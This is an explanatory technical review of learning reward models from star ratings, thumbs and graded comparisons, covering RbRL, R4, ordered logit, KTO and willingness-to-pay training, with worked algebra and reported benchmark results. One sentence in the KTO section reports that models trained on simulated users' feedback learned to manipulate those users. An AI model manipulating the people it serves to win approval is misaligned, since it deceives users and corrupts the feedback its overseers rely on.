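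White and colleagues explain that the probability of a class peaks when the return is at its midpoint. If so, training pulls all the trajectories with the same rating towards the same return, even if some are clearly better than others. However, the algebra shows that this is only true of classes in the middle of the scale. Let $m_i$ be the midpoint of class $i$ and $w_i$ its width. Then

$$(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1}) = (R - m_i)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}w_i^2$$

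The $R^2$ term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the fraction. If the person chose class $c$, the slope that training follows is

$$\frac{d \log Q_c}{dR} = 2k\Big(m_c - \sum_j Q_j m_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average midpoint, weighted by the model's probabilities. Training raises the return when this average is below the midpoint of the chosen class, and lowers it when the average is above. For a middle class, the average can equal the midpoint. For the lowest class, the average is always above the midpoint, because every other class has a higher one, so training pushes the return to 0. It likewise pushes returns in the top class to 1.

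The pull towards the midpoint also depends on $k$. With five equally wide classes and $k = 30$, the value White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula, predictions for the three middle classes settle very close to their midpoints. With $k = 1$, only those for the central class do, and training pushes predictions for the second class down to 0 and those for the fourth up to 1. These calculations hold the class boundaries fixed, but in training the boundaries move with the predictions.

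Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a $k$ near 1 after trying values from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated robots. For a four-legged robot rated on six classes, the average reward was 228 at $k = 0.1$ and 478 at $k = 1$, although the runs varied widely. They also tried a version of the formula that uses the squared distance from the class midpoint. This version gives the same probabilities as the original when all the classes are equally wide, by the identity above.

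RbRL's loss penalises larger mistakes more, because it places all the classes along a single line of returns. Wu and colleagues object that the loss ignores the order of the ratings, so that mistaking a 4 for a 3 is penalised as much as mistaking it for a 1, but that is true of an ordinary classifier, which scores each class separately. Suppose the person chose the fourth of five equally wide classes and $k$ is 30. The loss is 1.7 if the predicted return is in the middle of the third class, and 11.1 if it is in the middle of the first.

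Even so, Wu and colleagues beat RbRL on six simulated tasks, with two to six rating classes, by combining its loss with a regression loss and learning the weight of each during training. They generated all 2,000 ratings for each test by dividing the simulator's hidden reward into classes at fixed boundaries, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with human raters.

White and colleagues tested RbRL with people. One of the researchers rated a running robot on scales with two to eight classes, and the robot learned best with three to seven. Another 20 people, all non-experts, taught robots both by rating clips as good or bad and by comparing clips. The robots learned about as well from the ratings as from the comparisons, or better, and people gave about 14 ratings a minute, against 8.7 comparisons.

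### R4: ranking one trajectory from each class

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the classes. Its method, R4, has no boundaries between classes and doesn't require trajectories with the same rating to have similar returns.

At each training step, R4 draws one trajectory from every class. If the person used three classes, numbered 0 to 2, then ranking the three trajectories from worst to best should give the ranks 0, 1 and 2, exactly matching their classes. R4 ranks the trajectories by their predicted returns and measures the mean squared difference between rank and class. Suppose the trajectories come from classes 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

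$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Ordinary ranks would make training difficult because a small change in a return usually leaves them unchanged, so they don't indicate which way to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one setting of the soft ranking gives 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

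Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. They call the set of solutions *complete* because it includes every reward function that fits the ratings, and *minimal* because it includes no others. They also argue that RbRL lacks this guarantee, because its loss may penalise the way the person's true reward function spreads returns within a class.

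The theorem assumes that the person has a fixed reward function, the model can represent it, and the person never puts a trajectory in the wrong class. It also assumes exact ranks, though a second theorem allows small errors, up to about 0.41 of a rank when there are four classes.

Real ratings break the assumption of perfect sorting. With the tenant's thresholds, an ordinary answer gets a 5 in 15% of cases and a clearly better one gets a 3 in 18%. A reward model could satisfy both ratings only by ranking the ordinary answer above the better one. Kharyal and colleagues analyse noisy ratings separately and find that, on average, the loss is smallest when a trajectory's rank equals its expected rating. R4 should therefore still find the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average. Random mistakes should cancel out, but a consistent bias will not. The analysis leaves out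 the fact that R4 picks trajectories according to their noisy ratings.

A minimal set of solutions can still be very large. With three classes, a reward function that gives them returns of 0, 1 and 2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0, 1 and 100. The two functions can lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain middling result and an even chance of the worst or the best. Both options have an expected return of 1 under the first function, but under the second the gamble's expected return rises to 50. Which function training finds depends on the network and on other settings, such as a penalty on large rewards.

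Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with RbRL on fixed sets of rated trajectories, changing only the loss. They then trained each robot with the resulting reward model and measured its performance with the simulator's hidden reward.

| Task | Source of ratings | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm reaching for a target) | simulated | −19.9 | −39.1 |
| Inverted double pendulum | simulated | 9,212 | 8,486 |
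| Half Cheetah (running) | simulated | 3,638 | 1,746 |
| Reacher | people | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | people | 1,410 | 724 |

Higher numbers are better in every row. With simulated ratings, only the Reacher difference in final performance was statistically significant ($p = 0.04$), but on the other two tasks R4 did significantly better over training as a whole. Kharyal and colleagues also moved some of the pendulum ratings up or down by one class. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings altered as RbRL did with 10%.

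Another set of tests compared R4 with RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons on six tasks, with new ratings added as the robots learned. On four tasks, R4 finished with a significantly higher return than every other method, but on the two tasks with a four-legged robot it had no significant advantage over RbRL. These tests are less clear evidence for the loss itself, because R4 also used its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing which clips to have rated. Removing these made little difference on two of the three tasks where this was tested. R4's simulated ratings were also far from coarse. On one walking task they began with 16 classes, so each rating could carry up to 4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a comparison.

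The human ratings in the table came from 8 participants, 7 of whom rated Reacher clips and 6 Hopper clips. They chose how many classes to use, ending up with between 4 and 12, and could add one if they saw a clip worse than any so far. Some put only one clip in a class, and many gave different ratings to clips with about the same hidden reward. With reward models trained on 100 ratings per person for each task, R4 was significantly better than RbRL on both tasks. Participants found the work easy, rating the overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

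The study was small, and several participants had a background in AI. They also received guidance on which behaviours were better, for example that several hops in a row were better than one. This probably brought their ratings closer to the hidden reward that the researchers used to judge the results.

The one-clip classes could cause problems in a larger application. R4 draws from every class at every step, so a clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw. If that clip is rated wrongly, the error has far more influence than an error in a class of fifty clips.

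### Ordered logit: learning the thresholds of graded comparisons

Chatbot developers mostly collect comparisons, and annotators often grade them. For these, Afsharrad and colleagues use the threshold model directly. Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the difference between the rewards of two answers. On a seven-level scale from "A is significantly worse" to "A is significantly better", six thresholds $\zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_6$ divide the possible differences into seven ranges. The probability of grade $k$ is

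$$P(\text{grade} = k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - d)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $\zeta_0 = -\infty$ and $\zeta_7 = +\infty$. Statisticians call this an *ordered logit* model. Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A is better by 1. The model gives a 20% chance of a tie, 24% of "slightly better", 26% of "better" and 12% of "significantly better". The remaining 18% goes to grades that favour B.

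Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the annotators' grades as probable as possible, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how much better "significantly better" is. Afsharrad and colleagues usually got better results when they made the thresholds symmetric around zero, which makes sense because the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary.

On its own, this procedure may never converge. In the example, a difference of 1 falls in the "slightly better" range, from 0.5 to 1.5, and that grade has a probability of 24%. Doubling every reward and threshold raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training example falls in the right range, scaling up all the rewards and thresholds always reduces the loss, so there is no finite best solution. Distances in a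 threshold model are measured in units of noise, so scaling them up amounts to assuming that annotators are almost perfectly consistent.

The training loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, because without it the thresholds and rewards both kept growing throughout training. The rewards have to fit between the thresholds, so the penalty limits them too.

Developers had already found simpler ways to use the grades, all of which adjust the Bradley–Terry loss for a plain win, $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is now the winner's lead:

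| Method | Loss | Settings, from strongest to weakest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(d - m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | $-m \log \sigma(d)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | $-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin method, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, keeps pushing the two rewards apart until the lead is well beyond the margin. Scaling, which comes from work on the HelpSteer2 dataset, counts a strong preference as three weak ones but sets no target for the lead. A soft label does set one, because its loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$. The target lead is 2.9 for a label of 0.95 and 1.1 for a label of 0.75.

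Afsharrad and colleagues object that someone has to pick these numbers by hand and that the numbers aren't based on a model of human judgement. The second objection is too strong for soft labels, because Liu and colleagues defined them as the share of people who prefer an answer, though annotators may not use the grades that way.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters as reward models on two datasets of human comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, both with seven levels. The table compares the symmetric ordered logit with whichever of the three simpler methods did best in each case. The percentages are the models' accuracy at picking the better answer on two benchmarks.

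| Dataset and model | RewardBench: ordered logit | RewardBench: best simpler method | RM-Bench: ordered logit | RM-Bench: best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3% | 80.2% | 65.1% | 65.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9% | 80.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 80.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7% | 80.5% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 62.0% |
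| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4% | 73.0% | 61.5% | 60.9% |

With Llama, the ordered logit won three of four comparisons and narrowly lost the other. With Mistral and Zephyr, it won four of eight. The test is demanding because each comparison is with the best simpler method in that row, which varies. Averaged over the six RewardBench results, the ordered logit scored 78.5%, scaling 76.8%, margins 75.4% and soft labels 73.8%. The ordered logit looks like a good default, but a developer with time to try all the simpler methods might do as well. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

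The ordered logit should be particularly good at predicting the grade itself. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing evenly among the seven levels, and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper's headline figures of about 55% and 85% are for HelpSteer3 validation data. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the simpler methods, and the best of these got 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one level. The learned thresholds also worked well with labels the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

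Afsharrad and colleagues also compared using the grades with plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores them. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, using the grades cut the number of wrongly ranked pairs on RewardBench from 433 to 282 (35%). The average size of a mistake, meaning how far the worse answer's reward exceeded the better one's, fell from 3.83 to 0.50 (87%). They take this as a sign that the remaining mistakes are close calls.

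The 87% figure is probably due in part to a difference in scale between the two models' rewards. The threshold penalty keeps the ordered logit's rewards small, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as rewards grow once most pairs are in the right order. If the Bradley–Terry model's rewards were 7.6 times as large, that alone would explain the whole difference. A fair comparison would divide each mistake by the typical gap between rewards in the same model, which the paper doesn't do.

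The size of the rewards matters if we read them as probabilities. Some of the Bradley–Terry model's mistakes were as large as 20, which corresponds to odds of nearly 500 million to one in favour of the wrong answer. Size matters less in training a chatbot, because if all the rewards are 7.6 times too large, the developer can divide $\beta$ by 7.6 and get exactly the same policy. The drop in the number of mistakes doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so it is the more reliable sign of improvement.

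### Thumbs without a second answer

Chatbot users usually give a thumbs up or down to a single answer, with no second answer to compare it with. A developer could fit a reward model to these ratings with a single threshold, but many prefer to train the policy on them directly.

The best-known method of this kind, *direct preference optimisation* or DPO, uses pairs. It starts from the exact solution given earlier, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales. Reading this backwards, we can work out the reward from how much the policy has changed:

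$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor for that prompt. Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But when two answers to the same prompt are compared, $Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels out. DPO can therefore put these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy on comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues show how to add thresholds for graded comparisons, but they haven't tested this version.

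*Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with learning from single ratings. The best policy makes an answer more likely only if its reward is above a baseline, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$, which is different for every prompt. Suppose a chatbot's answers to an obscure legal question mostly deserve a 2, while its answers to a simple sum nearly all deserve a 5. An answer that deserves a 4 should become more likely for the legal question but less likely for the sum. A single rating doesn't contain the baseline, and there is no second answer to the same prompt to compare it with, which would cancel the baseline out.

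*KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the baseline with a reference point from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and become less sensitive to further changes as either grows.

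Let $\rho = \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)]$ be the change in the log-probability of an answer, so an answer that has become twice as likely has $\rho = 0.69$. KTO gives each rated answer a value:

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\kappa(\rho - z_0)) & \text{for a thumbs up} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\kappa(z_0 - \rho)) & \text{for a thumbs down} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda - v$, where $\lambda$ depends on the answer's rating. Training therefore raises $\rho$ for answers with a thumbs up and lowers it for those with a thumbs down. The two $\lambda$s set the weight of each kind of rating, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the value levels off. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make models more factual, points out that treating the two kinds of rating separately helps when one is much more common.

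The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current and starting policies, which is also the average $\rho$ of the current policy's answers. An approved answer counts as a gain if its probability has risen by more than that. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, averages the divergence over all the prompts in the dataset. Because all prompts share this reference point, KTO does not adjust for the difference between the legal question and the simple sum.

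The S-shaped curve also affects which ratings matter most. If $\kappa$ is 1 and the weights are equal, an answer 4 units on the wrong side of the reference point gets only about 7% of the push that it would get at the reference point. This limits the damage from accidental clicks, but KTO also learns slowly from answers that the policy gets badly wrong. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, BCO, which uses the loss $-\log \sigma(\rho' - \delta)$ for a thumbs up and $-\log \sigma(\delta - \rho')$ for a thumbs down, where $\rho'$ is $\rho$ times a constant and $\delta$ is the reference point. This is the threshold model with a single threshold at $\delta$. Its push grows with the size of the mistake, so BCO learns more from the worst cases than KTO does but is more exposed to accidental clicks.

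Bai and colleagues deal with star ratings similarly, treating everything at or above a single cut-off, usually the median rating, as approved and everything below it as rejected. Ratings further from the cut-off get more weight, which again assumes that the numbers measure distances. The median can also be a poor cut-off, because if more than half the ratings are 5s, every 4 counts as a rejection. In tests with image generators, the method improved on earlier ones, but automatic reward models, not people, scored the images.

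KTO does surprisingly well with such a simple signal. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested it on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each comparison into one approved answer and one rejected answer. KTO matched or beat DPO, which used the same data as pairs. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer approved answers. In a related test, a training method that gave preferred answers a reward of +1 and the others −1 did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. GPT-4 judged most of the answers.

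Ethayarajh and colleagues say KTO's success does not depend on its data having come from comparisons. But a label taken from a comparison means "better than another answer to the same prompt", so it allows for the difficulty of the prompt. A user's thumbs up means that the answer passed that user's own threshold, which may be strict or generous. KTO's loss treats every thumbs up alike, whoever gave it and whatever the prompt was.

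KTO's link to psychology is also looser than its name suggests. Kahneman and Tversky estimated their value function from people's choices between sums of money. KTO uses a function of roughly the same shape but applies it to changes in a model's log-probabilities, and the developer chooses the weights for gains and losses. KTO does not estimate how a rater's approval differs from what they would endorse on reflection. Models trained with KTO on simulated users' feedback have learned to manipulate those users.

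## What can a short scale not reveal, however many ratings are collected?

More ratings shrink the random error in an estimate. They don't add information that the rating question failed to collect in the first place.

### Two answers that both earn a 4

Suppose the tenant receives two answers with latent scores of 0.4 and 0.9. She gives a 4 to any answer scoring between 0.25 and 1.04, so if her ratings contained no noise, both answers would get a 4 every time. A million such ratings would show only that each score lies between those two thresholds.

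Noise in the ratings separates two answers that would otherwise both get a 4. The better answer is closer to the threshold for a 5, so it gets a 5 more often by chance, while the other more often gets a 3.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average rating, latent score 0.4 | Average rating, latent score 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.93 | 4.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 0.60 |
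| 1 | 3.63 | 4.11 | 0.48 |

In the last row, with a hundred independent ratings of each answer, the gap is more than three times its standard error. Audio engineers use the same effect when they add a little random noise, called dither, to a signal before rounding it. Differences between raters' thresholds can also help, even if every rater is perfectly consistent.

Comparisons work the same way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal how much rewards differ, while noise-free comparisons generally reveal only their order.

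Like ratings in three classes, a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a gamble is worth taking. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an agent can take a safe action worth 0, or gamble on an even chance of winning or of losing 10. It should gamble if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who makes no mistakes ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last.

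With Bradley–Terry noise, the frequency of mistakes would reveal whether the win is worth 11 or 9. People would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. But a developer would need tens of thousands of comparisons of the same two outcomes to tell these values apart.

The developer would also need to know how the noise is distributed. Suppose answer A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and C beats D in 99%. Under Bradley–Terry, C's lead over D is 4.2 times as large as A's lead over B. It is 3.4 times as large if the noise follows a normal curve, and 32 times as large if the noise follows a Cauchy curve, which has far more extreme values. More comparisons of these two pairs would not show which figure is right.

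Comparing more pairs can rule out some curves. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats E 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats E 90% of the time, while the Cauchy curve predicts 85%. But this test only works if the noise is the same for every pair.

### The ends of the scale

As a chatbot improves, more of its answers lie far above the scale's thresholds, where each rating carries less information. For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, the loss can be written in terms of the approval rate. Let $z$ be the distance from the threshold up to the latent score, so that the approval rate is $p = \Phi(z)$. The formula for Fisher information then becomes

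$$J = \frac{\phi(z)^2}{p} + \frac{\phi(z)^2}{1-p} = \frac{\phi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

At 50% approval, this is the familiar 0.64. At 98% approval, $z = 2.05$ and $\phi(z) = 0.048$, so $J = 0.00234/0.0196 = 0.12$.

| Approval rate | Information per rating | Ratings needed to estimate the latent score with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 292 |
| 98% | 0.12 | about 840 |
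| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 8,800 |

A longer scale hardly helps once nearly all answers fall in its top category, because almost all the information is then in whether the rater chose that category. When 98% of the tenant's ratings are 5s, each rating on her five-point scale carries 0.121 units of information, compared with 0.120 for a thumbs up or down with its threshold between 4 and 5.

A developer can make up for this by collecting more ratings, but accidental clicks limit how far that works. Suppose 98% of ratings are thumbs up. If nobody clicks by accident, the latent score is 2.1 units above the threshold. If 3% of clicks are random, half of them up and half down, the approval rate among deliberate ratings is 99.5%, which puts the score 2.6 units above the threshold. If 4% are random, every deliberate rating must have been a thumbs up, and the latent score could be arbitrarily high. Unless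 the developer knows the rate of accidental clicks, they can't distinguish these cases, however many ratings they collect. Near 50% approval, the same uncertainty makes almost no difference to the estimated score.

Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because people can still prefer one excellent answer to another. But they have extremes of their own, as Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show. Suppose that in the training data A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. Two reward models both learn the second figure exactly but miss the first by 1%, one learning 99.99% and the other 98.01%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

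The lost differences can matter more at the bottom of the scale. Suppose a useless, rambling answer gets a 1, and so does an answer that tells the tenant to stop paying rent, which could get her evicted. If the second answer gets a thousand ratings and all are 1s, the tenant's thresholds imply with 95% confidence that its latent score is below about −4. A million ratings, all 1s, would lower that limit only to −5.8. The ratings would look the same whether the true score was −10 or −1,000.

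### Trade-offs between prompts

Training adjusts one set of weights that the chatbot uses for every prompt, so improving its answer to one question can worsen its answer to another. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, the developer needs to know how large the gain and the loss are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons of answers to the same prompt cannot always provide this information.

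In this setup, the developer has a preference between whole models, which implies a preference between any two answers to the same prompt. A training algorithm receives only the winner of each comparison and must choose from a set of feasible models, meaning those that training could produce. According to the theorem, no algorithm can pick the developer's favourite feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set, however many comparisons it receives.

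The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about medicine and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers the second. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong one.

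In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is worse overall by 99.6.

The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how often an algorithm will choose wrongly. No conflict arises if a single feasible model gives the best answer to every prompt. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation comparisons through a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. This evidence is only suggestive, because the loss on unseen examples can also rise without a trade-off, when a model generalises badly.

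Star ratings give a little more information than comparisons, because they put answers to different prompts on one scale. If a rater uses the stars the same way for every prompt, raising a medical answer from 1 to 5 is worth more than raising a poem from 4 to 5. But the stars don't show whether going from 1 to 3 on one prompt is worth more than going from 3 to 5 on another, or how bad an answer rated 1 was.

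### Can choice frequencies stand in for amounts?

One objection is that the theorem leaves out noise. Bradley–Terry and threshold models infer amounts from how often people choose each answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that if one person compared the same answers many times with Bradley–Terry noise, the frequencies would reveal that person's rewards up to an added constant. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing which model is best.

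Whitfill and Slocum's best answer to this is that how often raters prefer an answer may reflect how obvious the improvement is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a glaring spelling mistake, and accurate health information to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry gives both improvements about the same value. It could even give the spelling correction the higher value. If 99% of raters notice the spelling mistake and choose the answer without it, but only 80% do the same for the medical error, the first improvement is worth 4.6 and the second 1.4.

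They also object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, which isn't enough to estimate how often raters would prefer one to the other. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once.

Their remaining argument doesn't count against Bradley–Terry. They argue that the model implies a logistic distribution for the sizes of improvements, while the amounts their labellers gave were more tightly bunched. But the model assumes logistic noise in each choice, and the spread of improvements across a dataset depends on which answers the developer pairs up.

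### Asking people for an amount

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask labellers for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would be happy to spend to get the better answer rather than the worse one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements on answers from two existing datasets. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. One labeller put 6.34 on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, and one put 0.13 on a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

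To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum change the loss used in DPO:

$$L = \left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}(\rho_{\text{better}} - \rho_{\text{worse}}) - w\right)^2$$

As before, $\rho$ is the change in an answer's log-probability, and $w$ is the stated amount. Training therefore pushes the two answers further apart when the difference between them is worth more. On held-out data, the resulting model predicted willingness to pay with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. This suggests the amounts contain real information, but the comparison favours the new method because ordinary DPO was not trained on stated amounts.

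Whitfill and Slocum ran a small experiment to test whether the amounts lead to the right choice of model. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the model the labeller preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the result.

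They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset with each method. The first five rows show how often each trained model favoured the answer the labeller preferred.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
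| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts did not get more comparisons right overall. It did better on the comparisons labellers valued most and worse on style, as the method should. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them. The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At one setting of that penalty, the gap in the second row grew from 4 percentage points to 28.

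In another test, where a reward model supplied exact amounts, the new method scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The amounts people state are much noisier than the reward model's.

The labellers also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and actual payments were not very different, and they divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform tendency to exaggerate. But this also treats all labellers as caring equally about the answers they saw. No two labellers judged the same training examples, and in a small separate check, labellers agreed only about 67% of the time.

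Their theory also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. Another measure of preference strength is the payment a person would need to switch to a different option. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) notes that this measure works only if people understand the question perfectly, and that when the payment is in money, the measure's reliability depends on how quickly extra money loses value to them.

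Gambles can measure how much better one answer is than another without involving money. Suppose the tenant is indifferent between a mediocre answer and a gamble with a 90% chance of an excellent answer and a 10% chance of a disastrous one. The mediocre answer is then nine-tenths of the way from disastrous to excellent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* confirms that choices between gambles reveal these amounts even when the choices contain no noise. But the method requires people to weigh small probabilities consistently, and prospect theory gives reasons to doubt that they do.

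Neither approach removes rater bias. A tenant who likes hearing that her landlord is behaving disgracefully may also be willing to pay for it.

### Averaging over people who disagree

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns one developer and many prompts. A similar problem arises with one prompt and many people, because a developer who wants to satisfy users on average needs to know how strongly each user feels.

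Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a quantity called *distortion*. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a method actually produces, then take the worst case over all populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a constant $\eta$. A higher $\eta$ means that people choose the answer they like better more reliably. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

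$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 for $\eta = 1$, where people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 73% of the time. It is 2.5 for $\eta = 5$, where they do so 99% of the time. More reliable choices increase the possible loss, for the same reason that a perfectly consistent tenant's ratings can't separate two 4s.

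The proof describes a population whose comparisons don't reveal which answer has the highest average utility. With $\eta = 5$, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always choose the special answer and the majority choose against it 62% of the time, so the special answer wins half its comparisons overall. The other answers also tie with one another, so every pair is split evenly even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08.

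Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$ when training restricts how far the policy can move from its starting point, as it usually does. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in more than half of comparisons, reaches the limit exactly.

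The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that two populations with different average utilities can produce identical win rates unless the curve that turns utility differences into choice probabilities is a straight line. It suggests asking each person more than one question, or recording how long they take to answer, which can also indicate how strong a preference is.

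*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the developer can find pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. Asking each person which of two answers they prefer is then enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. Two such comparisons per person, or one that also records whether the preference is strong, are enough to learn the whole distribution of people's tastes.

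However, Ge and colleagues also give everyone's list of weights the same overall size, so nobody cares more about the answers in general than anyone else. This excludes populations like the one in the proof, where the minority's preferences are ten times as strong as the majority's. Voting researchers have looked for ways to record such differences directly. For example, *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) considers ballots on which voters can mark one option as much better than the next.

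Losses in real populations may be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured how well the learned choices suited different groups. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A method that accounted for group membership reduced this to 1.08. But to calculate these figures, Brodkey and colleagues had to treat the coffee ratings as true amounts of utility.

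## What happens when raters' standards drift or differ?

The examples so far have used one tenant with fixed thresholds, but developers pool ratings from many people, often over months. The same answer may get a 3 from one person and a 5 from another, or a 3 in March and a 4 in June from the same person. This can happen for four reasons.

| Source of variation | Example | What changes in the threshold model |
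|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | The tenant gives an answer a 4 one day and a 3 the next, for no lasting reason | Only the noise |
| Stable differences between raters | One person's 2 is another person's 4 | Each rater has their own thresholds |
| Drift within a session | A rater gets tired, or judges each answer against the one before | A rater's thresholds move from hour to hour |
| Recalibration | A rater comes to expect more as chatbots improve | Thresholds rise with the quality of the outputs |

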